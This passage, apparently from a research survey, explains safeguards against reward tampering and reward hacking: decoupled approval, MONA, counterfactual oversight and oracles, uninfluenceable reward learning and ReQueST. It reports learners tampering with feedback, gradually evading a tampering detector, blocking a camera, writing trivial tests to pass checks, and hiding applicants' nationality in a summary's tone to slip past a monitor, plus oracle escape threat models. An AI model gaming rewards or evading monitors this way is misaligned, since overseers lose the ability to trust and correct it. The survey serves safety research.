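The last term is the product of the averages of c(s′) and ∇ log π(k | s), because c(s′) depends on the action, ∇ log π(k | s) depends on the query, and the learner drew the two independently. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) over all queries is the gradient of the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and only the uncorrupted update remains.

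In the example, let a single parameter z set the probability of work to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), starting at z = 0. The gradient is then ½ for work and −½ for tampering. The average change in z, leaving out α, is

- ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 10 × ½ = −2.25 for ordinary learning, which moves towards tampering;
- ½ × 6 × ½ − ½ × 5 × ½ = 0.25 for decoupled learning;
- ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 0 × ½ = 0.25 with no corruption at all.

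The proposition is about averages, so single updates can still be noisy. The learner in the example observes values from 0 to 11 while trying to detect a difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues also prove that, for a policy that mixes two fixed policies, the average update never lowers expected approval. They can't prove that a neural network will reach the best policy, because its training may settle on a worse one even when the feedback is clean.

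### What the learner ends up with

The proof doesn't require the teacher to recognise tampering. In the example, her rating of 0 can mean that she sees no use in pressing the button. Uesato and colleagues regard this as an advantage over schemes that punish tampering.

The proof also does not use Uesato and colleagues' separate assumption that the engineer's approval is accurate. Suppose she believes the cracked bridge is sound, and rates "declare it finished" at 1 and "send down a diver" at 0.4. With an average corruption of 5, the decoupled learner observes 6 and 5.4 on average, and learns to declare the bridge finished. Proposition 7 guarantees that it learns her uncorrupted approval, including her mistake about the crack.

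Persuasion usually breaks the other assumption, that corruption is the same for every query. If the learner convinces the engineer that a heap of girders is a bridge, her approval rises only for building heaps. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the observed feedback specifically for queries about itself. If tampering in the example instead adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, then at even odds the decoupled learner observes 5 for tampering and 1 for work, and learns to tamper.

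The result depends on how often the learner already tampers. If it tampers with probability p, the ratings of tampering it receives average 10p, which is below 1 when p is under 10 percent. An ordinary learner observes a rating of 10 for tampering at any value of p. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee holds when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

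### How Q-learning can go wrong

They also built a decoupled version of Q-learning, which moves its estimate Q(s, k) for action k towards each rating of k it observes. Drawing the action and the query independently at each step was not enough, because both depend on a policy that changes during training.

Suppose the learner in the original example spends half its time in a phase where it picks "tamper" 90 percent of the time, for both actions and queries, and half in a phase where it picks "tamper" 10 percent of the time. Tampering adds an average of 9 to the ratings in the first phase and 1 in the second. Nine in ten queries about tampering fall in the first phase, so the ratings of tampering average 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Nine in ten queries about work fall in the second, so the ratings of work average 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.8. If the learner pools the ratings from both phases, tampering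 averages 5.4 higher than work, even though work averages 1 higher within each phase.

The remedy is an *importance sampling correction*, which divides the size of each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then move the estimate further, and both phases count equally for each action. In this example the averages return to 6 and 5. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the differences between the learner's estimates converge to the differences in the teacher's true approval.

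They tested this on a two-action task with the same numbers, running each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the learner's estimates favoured the right action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval learning. The decoupled policy gradient reached the same threshold in 95 runs, and the ordinary policy gradient never did. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, the decoupled policy gradient always reached at least 80 percent of the return of the agent that supplied the approval, while ordinary approval learning did so in 35 percent of them.

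### REALab

The larger experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world designed for studying tampering. Feedback reaches the learner through *registers*, pairs of blocks that store a number as the distance between them. The learner can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is in a locked room that opens when the learner stands on a sensor. Taking the apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The approval came from a neural network they had trained on the same task with uncorrupted rewards.

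| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards it cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

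The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The agent trained with the decoupled policy gradient disturbed them no more often than that.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval and the short horizon. Approval agents without decoupling tampered only when they met a register on their way to the apples, since they gained nothing by seeking one out. Decoupling then cut the tampering rate from 18 to 6 percent for policy gradients and from 26 to 12 percent for Q-learning. These drops are larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was under 3 percentage points, although each agent had only two runs. The difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents is too small to mean much.

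The penalty for detected tampering failed, even though the detector had caught every episode in which a separately trained standard agent tampered. The learner began moving both blocks a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

In a second task, a network trained to avoid tampering gave the approval. Standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while all the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1 to 3 percent. A teacher who disapproves of tampering may therefore make decoupling unnecessary in some tasks.

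The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. Uesato and colleagues add that decoupling may make feedback harder for a person to give, because she has to imagine an action's result instead of observing it. Decoupling could therefore increase teacher error while reducing tampering.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the approval and the short horizon but have the teacher rate the action the learner takes. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a learner earns high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that would not have been enough separately. At each step i, the learner maximises

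rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the teacher's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The teacher must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA learner has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but no incentive to control later ones. The bridge system would have no reason to move a crack below the waterline today to pass an inspection next month. It could still learn to paint over the crack if the engineer mistook the paint job for good maintenance, because that takes only one step.

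They tested this on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for each test the code passed. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, models wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test was a list already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

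In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct label 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

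The MONA model scored close to this limit. The ordinary model exceeded it while almost never triggering the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant earning $61,468 with expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that the same figures left an otherwise identical English applicant "very little disposable income". The model still conveyed nationality through tone when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward. The monitor therefore did not cause the model to hide the information.

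In a third experiment, a learner on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could push in two if it first used one of them to block a camera. Learners with long horizons blocked the camera and MONA learners did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which also made it more likely to block the camera. Random noise doesn't represent a teacher like the engineer, whose errors are all in the same direction.

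They also tried a form of approval that they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval of the summary. The learner could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy's decisions depended on the applicant's nationality, which the copy was not told. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the teacher, not on what the action leads to.

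This makes the learner more dependent on the teacher's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues for reducing sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Liang and colleagues show human raters a simulated outcome of the model's answer before they judge it. This can correct raters who would otherwise have misjudged the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also bring back multi-step hacking, as the frozen copy did.

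The restriction reduces performance. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA learner would be unlikely to find such a move, because its teacher would not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

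A teacher could try to avoid such misjudgements by consulting better forecasters, for instance through a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that nobody wanted this. The teacher would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

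## Feedback taken from a world the learner did not influence

A learner can defeat the schemes described so far by convincing the engineer that a heap of girders is a bridge. Another approach is to have the learner aim for the answer she would have given if events had gone differently, for instance if the learner had never spoken to her. Persuading her would then gain the learner nothing, because it would not change that answer. Designers can sometimes make the alternative events happen occasionally, at random, which gives the learner examples to train on. Otherwise, the learner has to infer what she would have said.

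### Judging one decision in a hundred

People can control an automated system by making its decisions for it, or by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Both take a lot of time. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano proposed that the system flip a biased coin whenever it needs feedback. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults a person, who can reply long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. Christiano calls this *counterfactual oversight*.

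Suppose the bridge system makes 10,000 decisions a month and the coin comes up heads 1 percent of the time. The engineer then judges about 100 decisions. At an hour each, this takes her 100 hours instead of 10,000. If she spent ten hours on each, reading plans and sending down divers, she would still need only 1,000 hours. Christiano adds that a whole democracy could fill her role, because the answer can arrive so late.

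His example uses a rate of 0.001 percent, at which 10,000 decisions would probably produce no judgements. He gives two reasons not to lower the rate to zero: a person who is never consulted forgets how to do the job, and the learner needs some examples of her judgements to predict others. A capable learner might need only a few, since anyone who has heard a person ask for care with some boxes can predict that she would object to dropping them.

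The learner has to predict a score that depends on an event it cannot foresee. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[score | a, the teacher judges a].

*Concrete approval-directed agents*, another of Christiano's essays, applies this to approval-directed agents. The system carries out 99 percent of its actions without review. For the other 1 percent, a second learner decides whether to challenge the action, and a human operator scores it only if it is challenged. The system does not carry out challenged actions, so their effects can't alter the operator's score.

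The operator still has to read a description of the action, and the description could mislead or threaten her. Christiano says it is unclear how well the scheme would resist such attacks once the systems are much more intelligent than their users. The coin also doesn't undo earlier flattery, so the scheme still depends on the short horizon of approval-directed agents.

### Training examples the learner cannot recognise

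Ordinary supervised learning trains a system on labelled examples and then puts it to use. Conditions may change after training, and the examples may contain accidental patterns, such as every sound bridge being photographed in summer. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains how random review deals with both problems. After the learner makes a decision, a coin flip determines whether the teacher judges it, so any decision may become a training example. If the learner can't predict the flip, the decisions the teacher judges can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a learner that behaves well on them must also behave well on the others.

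That guarantee applies more to common behaviour than to rare disasters. If the engineer would object to 3 percent of the system's decisions, 100 random reviews have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If she would object to only one in 10,000, the chance is 1 percent. Christiano accepts that for some problems even a few failures are too many.

The guarantee also stops holding when the teacher is no longer there to supervise. In *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano imagines a system that trains each morning on observations from earlier days, marked with the current date, and then works unsupervised until the next morning. Suppose an observation is labeled "November 29", but the system can tell from the sun's position that it is November 30. Christiano isn't sure whether the system should predict what the teacher will say on December 1 or what she would have said on November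 29 if someone had shown her the next day's data.

As a safeguard, Christiano suggests a second network that stops the system when that network is more than 99 percent confident that an observation could not have come from the training data. But it would reject every observation with a calendar in it. A third network could generate realistic observations of the coming day for the teacher to judge in advance. Christiano calls the resulting scheme "not very good" and takes it only as a sign that the difficulty is practical rather than fundamental.

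### The counterfactual oracle

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still influence the world through its answers. If it predicts that a bank will fail, depositors who read the prediction may withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions has a reason to look for self-fulfilling ones.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the reason with a chance event E, which they call an *erasure*. In most episodes there is no erasure. The oracle gives its answer, receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. When an erasure happens, nobody ever reads it. An automated system records the answer, waits to see what happens in the world and scores the oracle's accuracy. If F is the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, S a scoring rule, and I_E equals 1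 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

Its expected value is P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]. The designers fix P(E), so the oracle can only improve the second factor. For the common scoring rule S = −(F − o)², that factor is

E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)².

Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o affects neither the mean nor the variance of F. The oracle does best by setting o = E[F | E], the value of F it would expect if nobody read its answer. If people read the scored answers, the oracle could also improve its score by pushing F towards its answer or by making F easier to predict.

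Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, a company's profit is a fixed number b. If the forecast o is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the profit becomes 0.7b + 0.6o. For a company with b = 6, a forecast of 10.5 would be self-fulfilling, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle instead learns to forecast 6, and when that forecast is public, the company earns 7.8. During training, the oracle's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others. Its public forecasts are therefore wrong by design, in this example by 30 percent of b.

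The oracle also has no incentive to persuade its users to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assume that some possible answer would succeed. If the answer is erased, nobody reads it. Otherwise, the oracle has already received its reward of 0 and shut down by the time anyone does. This protection depends on an automated scorer that the oracle can't manipulate. Their second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the system to a short list of harmless answers. This prevents escape but still allows self-fulfilling answers, since predicting that a share will rise can lead investors to bid up its price.

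### When the unread world differs from the real one

When users ask an oracle about future risks, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, a useful answer is one that helps them prevent what it predicts. For example, the oracle might predict that a bridge pier will collapse within a year if nobody reads the warning. The engineers read it and repair the pier, so the bridge stands. In that paper's version of the design, erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so users don't lose any real answers.

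With real erasures, the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the erased answers are scored. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when an erasure has hidden the oracle's answer. Users must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If they might, the first oracle could predict what happens when people read the second one's answer, which brings back the influence the design was supposed to remove.

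How people behave after an erasure depends partly on how much it surprises them. *Humans get different counterfactuals* discusses designs that rely on very unlikely events. People who witness such an event might conclude that their whole picture of reality is wrong. If the chance is one in a hundred, they can take the possibility seriously and commit in advance to a sensible response, rather than ignoring the result and immediately trying again. Rarer erasures lose fewer answers, but how people behave after them may be a worse guide to ordinary life.

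*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) reduces the oracle to a familiar method, and Christiano describes counterfactual oversight in almost the same terms. The main difference is that counterfactual oversight uses a person's judgement as the score, while Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle is scored on a measured outcome.

### Asking a parent about a career

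Both schemes divide the learner's work into separate episodes and set some aside for scoring. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner with a single continuous life, which learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. The paper's example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles the matter. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor one gives 1.

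A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *riggable* if the learner's choice of actions can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. Let ξ be the learner's prior beliefs about the world, π its policy, and e(h) the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The process is unriggable if, from any point in a history, the expected value of e(h) under ξ is the same for every π.

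The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the learner's history serves only as evidence about them. There must then be a rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each possible world μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ over μ of P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

Every uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable, because the learner can't expect its own investigation to shift its beliefs in a direction it chooses. The child's process can be riggable, unriggable but influenceable, or uninfluenceable, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

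| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask its mother even if doing so loses it 1 point under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Asking its father would have been better under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the learner's best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy under every reward function it might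 learn.

In the middle row, the child can't make either career more likely, but its choice of which parent to ask still affects what it concludes. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking if it asks its mother and certain of medicine if it asks its father. No fact about that world could make both conclusions right, so the process is influenceable.

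Another example shows why this can do harm. A coin flip assigns a chess program to white or black and gives it the goal of winning with that colour. Before the flip, the program can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. The probability that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

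Processes like this are also fragile, because new information can let the learner bias the answer. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a later post on the same example, supposes that the learner finds one parent's diary. If the diary shows that the mother is 90 percent likely to say "banker", while the father stays at 50 percent, the learner can raise the chance of that answer by asking her. In the post's other case, a ghost possesses whichever parent the learner asks and gives the answer itself. Finding the ghost's diary would change the forecast for both parents equally, so the learner would still gain nothing by choosing whom to ask.

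### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose the designers tell a learner to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The learner can't change what that person wrote. If the envelope will be filled an hour from now, the learner can write the note itself. To prevent this, the designers can specify the reward function that the envelope would have contained if they had never switched the learner on. A forged note is then useless, because it gives no information about what the envelope would otherwise have held.

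The general construction starts from a fixed default policy π, such as doing nothing. For each possible world μ, it takes the histories that π would lead to there and the reward functions that the original process would have learned from them:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ over h of P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The learner's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side. They can help the learner find out which world it is in, but they can't change that world's reward function.

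Armstrong and colleagues compared this with the original process on a small grid. The father stands one square from the start and the mother two squares away on the other side. Money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor are each one step from the start, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the default policy, the learner walks to the mother, so the counterfactual learner's goal is whatever she would say. They trained both learners by Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs. The table gives the reward of the best policy each learner found, counting the mother's answer as correct.

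| What the learner believes | Original process | Reward | Counterfactual process | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks father | 2.45 | Asks mother | 5.0 |
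| The parents agree, but on an unknown career | Asks father | 5.2 | Asks father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the original learner makes a pointless trip because its reward function doesn't change until it hears its mother's answer, even though it already knows what she will say. In the second row, it avoids its parents for the same reason. Until it asks someone, its reward function is an even mixture of banker and doctor, under which the money is worth 4.9. The counterfactual learner can act on a predicted answer without hearing it.

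The learner has to know how the teacher would respond under the default policy. Everitt and Hutter study a version of the construction with a "safe" default policy, designed to influence the teacher as little as possible. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, a learner that has seen how the teacher corrects reward functions can predict that she would have told it to collect diamonds, and it collects them without waiting for her. It can learn to make such predictions from experience only if people respond the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The learner still has a reason to seek information about the counterfactual answer, and Everitt and Hutter warn that it might interrogate the teacher by force to get it.

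The construction also makes later changes difficult. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and Hutter suggest that the learner should treat its learning process like its utility function and plan as though the process would never change, so that the learner doesn't resist having it replaced.

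### Uninfluenced and wrong

The counterfactual learner did well on the grid partly because Armstrong and colleagues counted the mother's answer as correct. If the father is instead the one who knows which career suits the child, and all four combinations are equally likely, the original learner averages 5.2 and the counterfactual learner drops from 5.0 to 2.25. If both parents recommend banking to a child who should be a doctor, the process is uninfluenceable and both learners take the money.

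Counterfactual oversight has the same problem if the engineer on the river bank can't see below the waterline. Suppose 600 of the system's 10,000 decisions declare a pier sound when it is cracked underwater. About 6 of them will be among the 100 she reviews, and she will approve all 6. Because the reviewed decisions are chosen at random, the system will treat the other 594 the same way. Christiano says that if a system predicts people very well, its remaining failures will be either prediction errors or failures that human oversight would have shared. The hours that the scheme saves could be used for a diver's inspection, but only if the engineer thinks of sending a diver.

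An oracle can avoid the engineer's mistake if it is asked whether the pier will still be standing in a year, because its score then depends on the pier. But Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict their oracle to questions that designers can specify fully and whose answers can be measured automatically. If the oracle is asked how the engineer would rate the bridge, its best answer is the rating she is expected to give, including her error.

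A learner that relies on counterfactual feedback can keep a mistake that it has helped to correct. Suppose the default policy is to do nothing, and under it the engineer would have looked at the pier from the bank and reported that it was sound. In the actual world, the learner films the pier under water and shows her a crack, and she changes her report. Everitt and Hutter point out that a counterfactual learner may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. This learner would go on treating the pier as sound. The designers could prevent this with a default policy that begins by sending down a camera, but they would have to suspect a crack beforehand.

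## Questions about imagined situations

Counterfactual learners have to infer what the engineer would have said if events had gone differently. Designers can also describe a situation that never happened and ask her about it now. This lets her judge cases that no collection of real examples could contain. Demski proposed such questions to deal with a fault in learning from labels that remains even when every label is correct and nobody tampers.

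### The recorded-label hypothesis

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski divides the bridge system's learning into two parts. One part builds a model of the physical world and is trained only to predict accurately. The other is a classifier that takes the state of that model as input, instead of camera images, and classifies whether it contains a properly built bridge. A video of a bridge then doesn't count, because the modelled world contains no bridge. The division also helps when the learner's model of physics changes, say from solid blocks to atoms, because the designers can retrain the classifier on the old examples, represented in the new model.

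The designers want the labels to support the *intended hypothesis*, that "success" means somebody has built a bridge. But the *recorded-label hypothesis* fits the labels at least as well. It says that "success" means a physical situation that people recorded as a training example for this system and labelled a success. A good world model can represent this, because filming, labelling and storing examples are physical events. Demski is talking about the particular situations in the system's own training records, not whatever people *would* label as a bridge.

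On the training data, the recorded-label hypothesis is never wrong, because it predicts whatever label was recorded for each example. The intended hypothesis mispredicts the label wherever the engineer was wrong, as with the bridge that had a crack below the waterline. A preference for simple hypotheses may not rule out the recorded-label hypothesis, which Demski counts among the "simple-but-wrong". A learner that adopted it would succeed, by its own standard, if it got its work into the training records with a favourable label, even if the work was not a bridge.

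The designers can't refute the hypothesis with more negative examples, because they would need one that they had labelled a failure but that the records showed as a success, and no example can have both labels. One commenter on the post asked whether this was just overfitting, as when a system that learns the piano in a green room concludes that playing the piano means playing it in a green room. Designers can correct that mistake by using rooms of other colours, but they can't correct this one in the same way, because every labelled example was labelled by somebody, whatever the room.

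### Bridges in a world without people

Demski suggests having people judge the learner's hypotheses as well as its examples. He isn't sure exactly how this should work, but in one version people classify made-up examples, some set in worlds where nobody is evaluating bridges. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts in such a world and in other cases.

| Situation | Engineer's label | Intended hypothesis | Recorded-label hypothesis |
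|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bridge in the training data | Success | Success | Success |
| Video of a bridge in the training data | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Bridge with a hidden crack in the training data | Success | Failure | Success |
| Imagined world with a sound bridge and no people | Success | Success | Failure |
| Imagined world where people recorded a heap of girders as a successful bridge | Failure | Failure | Success |

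The sound bridge and the video do not help the learner decide which hypothesis is right, and the cracked bridge is evidence for the wrong one. Both imagined worlds are evidence against the recorded-label hypothesis, but the hypothesis that "success" means whatever the engineer would answer if asked fits every row.

The test works only if the learner looks for labels inside the imagined world. When the engineer answers a question about an imagined situation, her answer also becomes a label in the real training data. A variant of the recorded-label hypothesis that looks up each description in those data would fit her answers perfectly. To exclude this variant, the designers must ensure that the classifier's input describes only the imagined world and reveals nothing about the question or the record of her reply.

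Demski cautions that someone has to explain the learner's models in terms people can understand, which he calls "its own pandora's box". The learner may represent an imagined world as thousands of numbers inside a neural network. If the engineer gets a short description of that world, she judges the description, which may omit the detail on which two hypotheses disagree. In the comments, Demski considers having the system learn what a person would want it to do in each situation, rather than what the person values. He expects the same difficulty, because the person would have to be told everything the system was thinking.

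### How ReQueST chooses its questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned questions about imagined situations into a working algorithm, though for a different purpose. They wanted a learner to find out about dangers without running into them. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), has three stages:

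1. The learner explores, usually at random, and trains a model that estimates how likely any trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is.
2. It invents trajectories and asks the teacher to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It trains several neural networks on the answers, and their average prediction becomes the reward model. This stage repeats until the teacher is satisfied.
3. The learner enters the real environment and plans its actions using both models.

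In the second stage, the learner searches for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the trajectory's estimated likelihood, J(τ) measures how useful a question about it would be, and λ sets the importance of realism. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, and each produces its own questions. One looks for trajectories on which the networks disagree. Another looks for high predicted reward, so that the teacher can point out behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good. A third looks for low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger, and a fourth looks for trajectories unlike any the teacher has labelled.

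They illustrate the idea with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a runaway trolley to another track. Suppose that in every training example, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. A teacher who wants to minimise deaths and a teacher who refuses to harm one person to save others would give all these examples the same labels. The two teachers would disagree if the current track had more people but the other was not empty. That case is rare in ordinary experience, so the learner has to invent it.

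The experiments used simulated teachers that labelled trajectories with a known reward function. In one task, the learner moved around a square map with a goal and a trap. It started near the goal during training but near the trap in the test. Learners that could ask only about places they had visited never found out about the trap, and failed 75 percent of the time in the test. ReQueST could ask about any point on the map, including points the learner could not have reached in one step. Its reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and the learner never entered the trap.

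The questions also exposed a mistake in the reward model before the learner could act on it. In the first examples, neutral states were in one corner and good ones were further up and to the right, so the model predicted that going past the goal would be even better. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore ended in the far corner, and the simulated teacher labelled them neutral.

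ReQueST helped less when the test started in the same place as training. It did no better than learners that asked about real trajectories, and sometimes did worse, except in a car-racing game. It outperformed them there, mostly because they rarely asked about driving off the road.

### Real people and blurry apples

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated teachers with paid contractors. The learner moved around a 3D arena with two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the learner stepped on a button. In one version, the learner could fall off the edge.

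Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each, having been told to stay away from the edge. A neural network trained on these 160 hours of play learned to generate video of what the learner would see after any sequence of actions. A contractor then watched 500 short clips of imagined random behaviour and drew a curve for each, showing how well the learner was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the learner approached an apple and fell to its minimum near the edge. After training a reward model on these curves, Rahtz and colleagues generated 200 more clips, half with the highest reward they could find and half with the lowest. The two rounds of feedback took only 10 hours.

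| Learner | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 | Fell in about half of the episodes |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | Fell more than 900 times during training, even in the best case |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training |

All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Removing the recordings of those falls and repeating the whole procedure did not significantly change how safely the learner behaved.

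Another version of the arena tested for tampering, using reward blocks like those in REALab. The standard learner pushed the blocks as far apart as it could and barely ate any apples. The ReQueST learner took its reward from the model trained on the contractors' curves, so moving the blocks did not increase its reward. The contractors had also marked going near the blocks as bad. The ReQueST learner was the only one that could do the task, although it still sometimes touched the blocks when the arena was small.

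This is some evidence that people can warn a learner about tampering it has only imagined. But the experiment doesn't test Demski's proposal. The reward model rated one video frame at a time, and nothing in a frame shows whether anyone labelled it, so the model could not have represented the recorded-label hypothesis. The contractors also judged what the learner would see rather than the state of the world, so a convincing video could have fooled them.

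The imagined clips were sometimes hard to judge. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and some long clips dissolved into a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw 0 if they couldn't tell what was happening, but 0 was also the value for a clear view of an empty wall, so the learner could not distinguish uncertainty from a clip with nothing good or bad in it. Rahtz and colleagues looked for bad curves by training a small reward model and checking the curves it fitted worst. This can catch a careless curve, but it can miss a mistake that a contractor makes in every clip, because the model will learn to fit that mistake well.

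They expect better generative models to produce clearer video, but clearer video doesn't help a person who fails to recognise the danger it shows. They warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognise. Their method also needs warning signs before a situation becomes unsafe. A person can see a learner approaching a cliff, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip.

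### Who invents the questions

Later methods change who chooses the imagined situations and who judges them. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that ReQueST's search for useful trajectories is slow and keeps the teacher waiting between rounds. In their method, DROPJ, a person spends a few minutes driving a car inside the learned simulator, where crashes do no damage. The person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and says whether safety was the reason for each choice.

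A person's reason for preferring a clip changes the strength of the training signal. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest one setting in which a clip counts as preferred with probability 1 if the other clip was unsafe, but with probability 0.75 if the person just thought it showed better driving. In experiments with real users, letting a person create the clips greatly reduced the computation needed. Giving reasons could make the deployed car significantly safer, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety. A person is likely to create situations that people can understand, but an engineer who never thinks about cracks below the waterline would not create a clip of one.

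*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses no simulator. In its method, EARS, language models propose a short list of measurable features for a task and guess the range of each. An imagined trajectory is just a set of totals, such as 100 critical cases and 30 days of lockdown in a pandemic. Because the program picks the totals at random, many combinations could never occur.

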